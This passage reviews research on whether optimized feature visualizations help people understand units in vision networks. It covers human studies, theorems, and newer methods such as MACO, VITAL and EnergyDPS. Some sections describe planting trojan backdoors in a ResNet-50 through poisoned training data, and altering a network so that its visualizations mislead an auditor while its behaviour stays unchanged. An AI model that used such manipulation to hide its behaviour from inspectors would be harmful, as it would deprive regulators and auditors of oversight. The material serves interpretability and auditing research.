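*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests whether people can distinguish the part of a photograph that activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it. Each photograph strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and was shown in two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels hidden. In one copy the square was placed where it left the activation highest, and in the other where it left it lowest. Participants looked at nine reference images and were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. This task should favour optimized images, since their supposed advantage over photographs is that they contain only what causes the response.

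Fifty crowdworkers did the task in each of five conditions. The two lead authors also did it, to estimate the best that people can achieve. Chance was again 50%.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Two lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
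| None | 60% | 62% |

Among the crowdworkers, only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. Optimized images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Much of the success didn't depend on reference images, since always choosing the copy that leaves the photograph's main object visible is correct 63% of the time.

A square can't cover an irregular feature exactly, and in some trials the two copies activated the channel almost equally. Both problems make any real difference between the conditions harder to detect, and the margins of error are 3 to 4 percentage points. Optimized images could therefore still have a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

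### Newer and larger networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test of choosing between two photographs with nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the others were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, but only about 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

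With photographs from the dataset, people scored around 80% for every network. Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in those trained on more data, and no network did better than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. The most modern designs did slightly worse. Photographs helped more than optimized images for all nine networks, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, although its optimized images helped more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

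Scores for optimized images are a poor way to compare networks, because researchers had developed the optimization method mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted only the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. Scores for dataset examples don't have this problem.

For two networks, they also made the question harder by using less extreme photographs. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so only about 1% of the dataset activated the unit more. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with optimized images fell almost to chance.

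Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what it detects. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could apparently rule out one photograph by its resemblance to the weakly activating images. The original scores for these networks were 83% and 80%, so subtracting the new baselines reverses their order. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study are therefore unreliable. The flaw can't fully explain the advantage of photographs over optimized images, because photographs also had an advantage in 2020 when participants saw no weakly activating images.

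Testing every unit of InceptionV1 on people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that chooses the photograph that looks more like the reference images. Its scores for single units correlated with people's at 0.80, and it correctly predicted which untested units would be easy or hard for 236 new participants. They then ran the program on more than 70 million units in 835 networks, with dataset examples as the references, and units in more accurate classifiers scored lower. Any flaw in the human task also affects these scores. The program's success in predicting people's scores from visual similarity also suggests that people may solve much of the task by matching pictures, without working out what the unit detects.

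### Finding planted faults

Dataset examples can't reveal a fault that nothing in the dataset triggers, but optimized images might. The tests with photographs don't measure this possible use. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such faults, or trojans, in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of the training data. For example, the network learned to classify any image with a smiley-face sticker as a bullfrog. Four of the triggers were stickers, four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network more likely to classify an image as a cicada.

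A survey of 1,000 people followed, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Participants picked each fault's trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Optimized images of the affected class output, made with the scaled waves of the 2017 article, showed no convincing sign of success. They became some of the most useful images in the survey when the only change was to store each one as a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, as in the patterned fooling images of 2014. Three related methods also did well. They search for a patch that fools the network when pasted into other pictures, and use an image generator or real photographs to keep the patch recognizable. No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked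 for the styles. People who saw all the images did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Casper and colleagues also optimized images for the ten hidden units that most increased the affected class's score. These were less helpful than images of the class output itself. The researchers suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through many units together, and that images of individual units add distracting details. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a fault by browsing a catalogue of units such as Microscope.

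The benchmark has only 12 planted faults. These tend to be unusually strong associations, and choosing from eight options is easier than answering an open question, so real faults may be harder to find. Casper and colleagues developed two of the most successful methods, and Casper had helped to develop a third. Nobody in the survey saw dataset examples, so the results don't contradict the experiments in which photographs did better. However, 16 attribution methods were poor at marking the sticker triggers even in images that contained them, and most did little better than a simple edge detector.

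### Human studies since 2024

The direct comparisons of optimized images with photographs date from 2020 to 2023, and none found that the optimized images helped people more. Later experiments have mostly tested newer ways of making the images, or alternatives to single units.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an occlusion experiment in which 174 people predicted the activations of class outputs in three networks. They did significantly better with images from MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, than with images from the 2017 method. MACO treats an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in photographs, and optimizes only the waves' positions. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces another new method, likewise reports that its method beat existing ones in a study with 42 participants and 13 units of ResNet-50. The scores from 2020 and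 2021 may therefore underestimate how well optimized images work today. But the MACO experiment had no condition with photographs, so it doesn't show that the new images work as well as photographs.

Other researchers suspected that the units were part of the problem, because many are polysemantic. A better picture of a unit can't change that. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single units with directions, or combinations of units, found by non-negative matrix factorization, the technique Google used to group channels in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. In three experiments, all using photographs, 481 participants recognized the common pattern more reliably for directions than for units, especially in deeper layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports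 a similar advantage for combinations of units in AlexNet.

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues analysed the answers of 377 people about features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. Instead of choosing between two photographs, some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, and others described the feature in words.

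On a scale where chance is 50, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of similar size, including DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although that network had the lowest clicking score, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. This matters for studies that rely on ratings, such as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), in which 16 students judged whether each feature was interpretable.

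All participants in the 2026 study saw the photographs and heatmaps along with the optimized image, so the scores don't show how much the optimized image contributed.

### How far the experiments settle the matter

Most of these tasks use only photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues chose extremes because they made the task easier, and when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs in 2023, optimized images became almost useless. A unit also affects the network when it is moderately active, and Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that explaining only its highest activations is not enough. A defender of optimized images could therefore object to testing only extremes, but an optimized image also shows only an extreme, so the objection applies to the method at least as much as to the tests.

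Participants had only a few minutes of practice, whereas researchers may study a network for months. The experiments partly address this difference. Participants in 2020 learned after every trial whether they had been right, and those with experience of convolutional networks did no better than the others. Even the researchers who designed the occlusion task scored only 69% with optimized images and 73% with photographs. But none of these experiments tested people who had spent a long time studying the units of one network, as the Circuits group had.

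The experiments are least informative about how researchers combine optimized images with other evidence. A mixture of photographs and optimized images was no better than either kind alone in the occlusion task, and combining methods helped only slightly in the search for planted faults. People in both experiments could only look at pictures, whereas the Circuits group could also read the weights, draw test images and keep testing a label until it failed. In such work, an optimized image is useful if it shows something worth testing, such as the arms on Google's dumbbells or the comb-like lines on the curve detectors, even if it is a poor guide to how the network will respond to a new photograph.

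An experimenter could test this use by giving two groups the same tools for investigating a unit, showing optimized images to only one group, and counting the correct discoveries each group makes. Casper and colleagues came closest to this test, but their participants chose from a list of triggers rather than having to think of one.

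## Evidence that the images can mislead, 2023 to 2025

When people do badly with optimized images, it is hard to tell whether the task or the images are to blame. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for problems in the images. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2020 experiments in which photographs helped people more. They showed that someone can deliberately make the images misleading, and then looked for a similar problem in an ordinary network. They also proved theorems about how much anyone can learn from a unit's strongest input.

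### Altered networks and outside audits

Geirhos and colleagues define a visualization method as unreliable if someone can change a unit's image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They did this to InceptionV1. They could swap the images of its class outputs or replace them with arbitrary pictures, such as the *Mona Lisa*. When they changed the images of all the class outputs, the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and its top-5 accuracy from 88.9% to 88.3%.

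The altered network also gave the same answer as the original for 98.6% of 5,878 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a 50-layer ResNet, the researchers made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy. In 2025, *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* achieved a similar result without changing a network's architecture, and proposed a defence.

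This matters most when an outsider inspects a network. For example, a company whose model relies on people's gender might want to hide this from a regulator. If the regulator examines only optimized images, the company could replace the revealing ones. An auditor therefore can't treat a harmless image as evidence that a unit is harmless when the developer may have something to hide.

Tests on real images are safer against this kind of manipulation. The manipulation leaves the network's behaviour on real images almost unchanged, so a bias in that behaviour would still affect the test results. Looking at the dataset images that activate a unit most is not a complete safeguard, though. Geirhos and colleagues cite other work from 2024 that changed which images these are while leaving the unit's optimized images alone.

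They present the manipulation as a proof of concept and think such a scenario may rarely be plausible. An auditor who knows about a particular manipulation could easily detect it, but a determined developer could then invent another.

### The path through an ordinary network

Most developers have no reason to disguise their units, so it matters more whether the images mislead when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that an image optimized for the "cat" output can explain how a network recognizes photographs of cats only if the network processes the image and the photographs similarly. For instance, if some earlier units respond to paws, both the image and the photographs should activate those units.

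They tested this on an unaltered InceptionV1 by comparing the activations in each layer for pairs of images. Pairs of photographs from the same class gave the highest similarity one could hope for, and pairs from different classes served as the lower baseline. The remaining pairs combined a photograph with an optimized image for the same class, made with the method of the 2017 *Feature Visualization* article.

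Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the neurons in a layer from least to most active for each image and compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks. This form of the formula assumes no ties. ρ is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For example, a photograph might produce activations of 9, 5, 2 and 0 in four neurons, and an optimized image 500, 700, 90 and 10. Only the first two neurons swap ranks, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The much higher activations don't affect ρ, which is useful because optimized images usually activate units more strongly than photographs do.

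Geirhos and colleagues then scaled the result for each layer:

scaled similarity = (ρ_optimized − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

The scaled similarity is 0 when the optimized image is no closer to photographs of its class than photographs of other classes are, and 1 when it is as close as another photograph of the class. For example, if two photographs of the same class had a correlation of 0.5, two photographs of different classes 0.3, and the optimized image and a photograph of its class 0.35, the scaled similarity would be 0.25.

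InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers by the researchers' count, and the largest produces 802,816 activations per image. Comparing every pair of validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers picked ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each, and used a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images were no closer to photographs of their class than photographs of unrelated classes were, but the similarity rose in the later layers. Some rise at the end is expected, because the optimization raises the class score, which the network calculates directly from the last layer's channels. If the sub-layers are spread fairly evenly, the two-thirds point falls in the mixed4 blocks. The Circuits group had found detectors for wheels, fur and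 cars there, so the mismatch probably isn't limited to simple edges and colours.

### How much the check establishes

One possible explanation is that the network treats any unfamiliar kind of image differently. After a reviewer raised this, Geirhos and colleagues calculated baselines from two other sets of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO, which contains only objects from outside those classes. In all but the last few layers, the network processed two photographs of the same class much more similarly, even in NINCO, than it processed an optimized image and an ImageNet photograph of its class. They concluded that a change of dataset can't explain the result, unless optimized images differ from ImageNet far more than NINCO does.

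That exception is a serious possibility, since both of the extra datasets contain only photographs, while optimized images often have unnatural colours and repeated patterns. Running the same check on drawings of cats would help. If drawings also scored near zero in the early layers, the check might mainly measure how much an image looks like a photograph. A low score would then be a weaker objection to optimized images, because drawings can be informative too. The Circuits group learned a great deal about curve detectors from simple drawn curves.

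The scaled score also needs care in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, because the formula divides by that small gap. The researchers dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01, but just above that limit, a change of 0.01 in the raw correlation still moves the score from 0 to 1. They also published the unscaled values, so readers can check individual layers.

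The result also covers only the class outputs of one network and one way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. A curve detector in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it than a class output has, so its optimized image has less opportunity to take a different path. Applying the result to the Circuits work would require running the check separately on such units.

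An image can also pass the check and still mislead. In an example from the paper, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. If the unit's optimized image shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process the image much like a photograph, and the check will not detect that the cow is irrelevant.

### What a unit's extremes reveal about the rest

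Knowing where a function peaks generally tells you little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues formalized this observation in a set of theorems. They treat a unit as a function whose inputs (the pixel values) and output (the activation) all lie between 0 and 1. A user is given the inputs that produce the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. The user then has to predict the activation for a new input.

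This is more generous than real feature visualization, because gradient ascent can stop at a lower peak. Even so, two units with only two inputs each can defeat the user:

f(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1b

g(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9b

Both f and g have their lowest activation, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1), so their visualizations are identical. But at (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. If a measures how clearly an image shows a bird and b how clearly it shows a branch, f mainly detects birds and g mainly detects branches, yet the optimized image for each shows a bird on a branch. A user who predicts an activation of 0.5 for a bird without a branch will be off by 0.4 for either unit, and any other prediction will be further off for one of them.

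Geirhos and colleagues proved that for many kinds of function, no way of interpreting a unit's visualization can guarantee a better prediction of its activation than always guessing the midpoint between its lowest and highest activations. That guess doesn't use the visualization and is never off by more than half the range. For any unit and any method of prediction, some function of the same kind has the same visualization but differs from the prediction by at least half the range at some input.

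Their proof uses pairs of functions like these, with a single input:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Both f₁ and f₂ are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f₁ is still 0 but f₂ is 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which is off by half the range for both. (Each function has a flat stretch, so its lowest or highest point isn't unique. Tilting the flat stretches slightly removes the ties and hardly changes the values at 0.5.) A small ReLU network can compute either function exactly, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help the user.

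The theorems cover three tasks: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it to within a small error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. The last task resembles the choice between two photographs in the experiments with people. The table shows when a user who knows what kind of function the unit is can be sure of success:

| What the user knows about the function | Exact activation | Approximate activation | Closer to highest or lowest |
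|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its error | No | No | No |
| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit L | No | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of affine pieces | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No | No |
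| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, and two points determine it. A ReLU network consists of many affine pieces joined together. A function is monotonic if raising its inputs never lowers the output, or if raising them never raises it. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

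Convexity helps a little. The functions x and max(0, 2x − 1) are both convex and have the same extremes. They differ by only 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the best single prediction there is off by a quarter of the range.

A limit on steepness can help more. If a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its steepness never exceeds 1, it must be the straight line f(x) = x. With a limit of 1.2, its value at x = 0.5 must be between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2, f₁ and f₂ are both possible again, and the value at x = 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1.

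Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the visualizations of even a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs, and its accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%. Networks trained this way tend to be less steep, which might make their visualizations more reliable.

Their proof for affine functions with two inputs uses a different pair from the one above, a and 1 − b. Both functions are lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. They also make a small mistake in claiming that a user can recover the function exactly if its lowest point is at (0, 0), since 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b both have their lowest point there. The table's "no" is still correct, and the problem affects slightly more functions than the proof suggests.

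### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that predictions from optimized images can't be guaranteed to hold. They don't show that such predictions usually fail, because they don't address how often training produces the functions that would cause a failure. For the row about trained networks, Geirhos and colleagues constructed artificial training data for which the misleading function is the correct one to learn. They point out that their examples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but they leave open how often training on ImageNet produces such functions.

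The theorems also set a very strict standard of success. They measure a prediction by its largest error over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise. A user who predicted a unit's response correctly for every photograph ever taken could still fail because of one arrangement of random pixels. Geirhos and colleagues chose this measure for simplicity and write that the results could be extended to other measures. Finding out how well the images work on photographs still requires experiments with photographs.

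People who saw optimized images in the 2020 experiment did well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theorems, because people can interpret one unit correctly and still be wrong about another with the same visualization. They know of no way to tell the two kinds of unit apart in advance. The theorems do allow both kinds, but the participants' success suggests that people can interpret many of InceptionV1's units correctly, at least for photographs with extreme activations.

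A regularizer can also change which image maximizes a function. The theorems assume that every pixel can reach its maximum, so f and g are both maximized at (1, 1). If the image vector's length can't exceed 1, as in the first version of activation maximization, the preferred stimulus is proportional to the weights, about (0.99, 0.11) for f and (0.11, 0.99) for g. The images then show which input matters more. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make affine functions predictable. It does not solve the problem for deep networks, which are not affine.

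The same kind of argument applies to dataset examples. Two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and behave very differently elsewhere, and Geirhos and colleagues write that their theorems could be extended to cover this. No finite set of observations determines a function without some assumption about it. The theorems are therefore a poor reason to prefer photographs, though they are a good reason to reject the claim that an optimized image alone explains a unit. The check on InceptionV1 does favour photographs, since real images that strongly activate a unit by definition take the same path through the network as real images.

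The theorems also suggested that units closer to linear should be easier for people to interpret, and the researchers tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. For each unit, they started gradient ascent from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have higher scores in an earlier experiment with people, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. Over all 512 steps the correlation was a non-significant −0.13, and a different measure of straightness gave 0.02. The researchers call this very preliminary evidence.

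### Replies and advice

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the processing-path check with a different measure of correlation and also found that ordinary feature visualizations were unlike photographs in most layers. By this measure, images that started from a photograph, with a penalty for changing its activations in an earlier layer, were on average more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The starting point and the penalty probably explain part of this similarity, since both keep the image's path close to that of a real photograph.

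The same paper gives an example of how an image made this way can mislead. Strengthening the "school bus" output in a photograph of an iguana changed the picture substantially. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had associated something in the original with a school bus, although it had not. The paper recommends adding a map of the regions that mattered in the original photograph.

Another reply draws on an argument Fel and colleagues made in 2023, that an optimized image may have to depart from natural images to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant. *Sparks of Explainability* repeats this argument and cites Geirhos and colleagues among the studies that expose the method's weaknesses. The planted faults in the experiment by Casper and colleagues make this argument plausible. An image of the smiley-face sticker that triggered the "bullfrog" answer would show the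 user an important cause of that output, but it might still fail the check because it has little in common with photographs of bullfrogs. Methods such as *VITAL*, which matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing a unit's activation, could miss such a fault if the real images don't contain it.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied the method to a model that predicts activity in different regions of the human brain, where neuroscience already gives a rough idea of what the images should show. As expected, the patterns became larger and more complex from V1 to V4, successive areas of the visual cortex. But images optimized for a face-selective region raised its predicted activity to about four times the level produced by a photograph of a face. The images were therefore too extreme to serve as typical examples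 of what a region responds to.

Other researchers sometimes cite the 2024 result more broadly than the experiment supports. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, describes it as a finding that convolutional networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues encouraged this reading by concluding that feature visualization doesn't explain how neural networks process natural images, although they had checked only ten class outputs of one network.

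Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful. In a conference poster, they recommend it for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. Erasing the arms in real photographs, for example, could confirm a hypothesis drawn from Google's dumbbell images. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest building networks with a structure that makes their visualizations more reliable, though they don't propose a specific design.

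## Feature visualization for transformers and deeper networks, 2022 to 2026

Most of the evidence about optimized images comes from InceptionV1 and other convolutional networks. On deeper networks and vision transformers, the 2017 method often produces fine, repetitive texture that people can't interpret. Researchers have since tried keeping the images closer to photographs, visualizing something other than single units, and replacing optimized images altogether.

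### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

Fel and colleagues traced the problem to fine detail. They optimized ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class outputs and averaged the images' spatial frequency spectra. The optimized images had much more energy than ImageNet photographs at high frequencies, which carry fine detail. The researchers did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

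The 2017 method slows the growth of fine waves but sets no limit on it. In the earlier example, a fine wave grew a hundredth as fast as a coarse one because both had the same gradient. If the fine wave's gradient were 100 times as large as the coarse wave's, the two would grow equally fast. Fel and colleagues suspect that the scaling stops working when a network is too deep, though they don't show how depth causes this.

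Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), does set a limit, because it fixes each wave's strength, or magnitude, at its average in photographs and optimizes only its position, or phase. For a row of N pixels, the brightness at position t is

x(t) = Σ r_k · cos(2πkt/N + φ_k)

where r_k is the magnitude of wave k and φ_k is its phase. A fine wave with a magnitude of 0.1 keeps that magnitude however long the optimization runs. Adjusting the phases is enough to draw objects, because an edge appears wherever many waves change from dark to bright at the same point.

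MACO has half as many numbers to optimize and needs only two random transformations (added noise and a crop of about a quarter of the image). With almost no extra computation, it can also average the pixel gradients from all the steps and make areas with small gradients transparent.

The limit also rules out some accurate pictures. A close-up of gravel has far more fine detail than the average photograph, so MACO can't fill an image with realistic gravel, even for a unit that detects it.

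Most of the evaluation of MACO concerns how its images look. For one vision transformer, they were closer to photographs of the same class than the 2017 method's images were, measured by the network's own activations (a distance of 1,097 against 1,817). Six other classifiers assigned 48% to 84% of MACO's images to the intended class, against 25% to 62% of the 2017 method's. Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. In a test on a similar transformer, removing the noise and crops raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs.

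The occlusion experiment with 174 people is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the right answer depends on the network's response. MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images, and MACO images without transparency multiplied them by 2.5. Images from the 2017 method gave no significant improvement over no images. However, a participant who recognized broccoli in the image for the broccoli class output could often answer correctly by choosing the copy with more of the broccoli visible, without learning which details the network uses.

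### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* optimizes an image to produce the same distribution of activations inside the network as a set of real images, instead of maximizing a single activation. For a class output, the set is 50 random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, it is the 50 photograph patches that activate the unit most.

For each channel in several layers, the program does the following:

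1. It lists the channel's activations at every position for each real image and sorts each list.
2. It averages the sorted lists, so the lowest values are averaged together, then the second lowest, and so on.
3. It assigns the averages to positions in the new image by rank, with the highest average going to the position that is already most active.
4. It changes the image to reduce the squared differences between its activations and these targets.

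Suppose a channel has four positions, and two real images give it sorted activations of (0, 1, 2, 6) and (0, 1, 3, 8). The averages are (0, 1, 2.5, 7). If the new image currently gives (7, 1, 9, 8), the targets are (1, 0, 7, 2.5). The new image has the motif in three places but the real images have it in only one, so the program weakens two of the copies, regardless of where the third is.

Matching activations alone would also reproduce whatever tends to appear with a feature, such as the grass around a bird. For hidden units, *VITAL* therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method with its own rules for the backward pass, and faults in those rules can affect the image. When the researchers tried relevance scores on the class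 output "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe this as a trade-off because people recognize the whole mushroom more easily, but the network may rely mainly on the cap.

The table gives results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Images that ResNet-50 assigns to the intended class | Images that CLIP assigns to the intended class | Comparisons in which a hidden unit's image activates it more than a top photograph |
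|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 31% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 26% |
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% | 56% |

*VITAL*'s 99.9% is less impressive than it looks because ResNet-50, like InceptionV1, computes its class scores from the averages of its last channels. An image that exactly matched the activations there would get the same scores as the real photographs do on average. CLIP's result is more independent and close to the 69.1% that CLIP achieves on real photographs, but it also measures only whether the images look like the class.

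The last column, which covers 90 hidden units, is the most direct test of faithfulness. It compares the generated images with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. MACO's images lost about three-quarters of these comparisons, although they are made solely to raise the activation. *VITAL*'s images won slightly more than half, so *VITAL*'s images contain something that the units respond to, but the test doesn't show which part of the image causes the response.

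MACO's low scores may partly reflect the settings. In Fel and colleagues' work, other networks recognized 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a different ResNet. *VITAL* used smaller images, and in its test with larger ones, ResNet-50 recognized only 2.1%.

In a study of 58 people, participants rated *VITAL*'s images higher than those of the other methods, and their descriptions of its class images were closer to the correct class names. For hidden units, they judged how well each image matched photographs that activate the unit, which favours a method that starts from such photographs. The paper also shows failures, including an unrealistically shaped Persian cat and transformer images for "scorpion" that do not clearly show a scorpion.

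### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximizing

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single optimized image is the wrong thing to look for. They ask instead how natural images as a whole would have to change for a feature to be more active on average. With p(x) as the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) as the feature's activation, they look for the distribution q that stays closest to p while reaching a chosen average activation. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

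q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where a larger β means a higher average activation. An invented example with three kinds of image shows the effect:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share of natural images | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 0 | 90% | 67% | 16% |
| Weak example | 1 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Strong example | 3 | 1% | 15% | 72% |

As β grows without limit, only the strongest image remains, which is the target of activation maximization. If every photograph above a threshold of 0.5 were kept instead, nine out of ten selected images in this example would be weak.

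Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from q with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the generator estimates the finished image, and the program calculates the feature's activation for this estimate. The program then removes some noise and moves the image in the direction that raises the activation. This resembles the 2016 sampling formula but uses a much better model of natural images.

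Zhou and colleagues tested the method on features that a sparse autoencoder variant found in DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. They adjusted each method in the comparison until its images activated a feature about as strongly as the top four ImageNet photographs did. This makes the comparison fairer, because a method can't do better by producing attractive images that don't activate the feature.

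For 100 randomly chosen features, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made the images. On a scale from 1 to 4, EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Two language models gave similar ratings.

Both results concern appearance. The raters judged whether a concept was clear, not whether it was the right one, and they did not rate dataset examples for comparison. In another experiment in the paper, Zhou and colleagues also had EnergyDPS match the image to a text prompt. As they gave the prompt more weight, the pictures changed completely while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They present this as a reason not to guide the generator with text. It also shows that very different pictures can activate a feature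 about equally, so a researcher can't tell from activation alone which picture describes the feature best.

The diffusion model can also add things that usually appear with a feature, as the image generators of 2016 could. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. EnergyDPS is slower than MACO and needs more memory.

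### Optimized images of sparse autoencoder features

Fine detail is one reason transformers are difficult to visualize, but Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found that the choice of unit can matter more. For each photograph, they identified the six neurons that contributed most to the classifier's answer and used MACO to make one image that activated all six. They then checked whether the classifier gave this image the same answer as the photograph.

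The classifier reproduced its answer from the images 92% of the time with ResNet-50, but only 11% with a vision transformer. Using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons raised the transformer's figure to 99% but lowered ResNet-50's to 83%. The optimization method, MACO, was the same throughout, so it can work on this transformer when given a suitable target. The result shows that the images contain enough of what the classifier uses to reproduce its answer, but not that people would interpret them correctly.

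*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combines optimized images with changes to the network's weights. Flovik adapted ResNet-18 to ten ImageNet classes, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer. For the feature most active on golf balls, gradient ascent from noise produced round shapes first and then a dimpled texture. The optimization used penalties and random transformations much like those of earlier methods.

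The picture adds little in this case, because Flovik had chosen the feature for its response to golf balls. The other steps are more informative. Heatmaps show where each feature is active in a photograph, and changing the weights shows what the feature does. To suppress a feature, Flovik reduces each of the classifier's final weights in proportion to the feature's share in the corresponding activation:

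w_new = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the feature's contribution to that activation and α is the strength of the edit. For a weight of 2 and a contribution of 0.5, an α of 1 halves the weight and an α of 2 removes it. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes.

Another feature responded to church towers and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which suggests that the network has other ways to recognize a church. Flovik identified this feature from photographs, not from an optimized image. Flovik cautions that the study covers simple datasets and well-understood networks. In a test with 100 classes, the classes shared more of the features.

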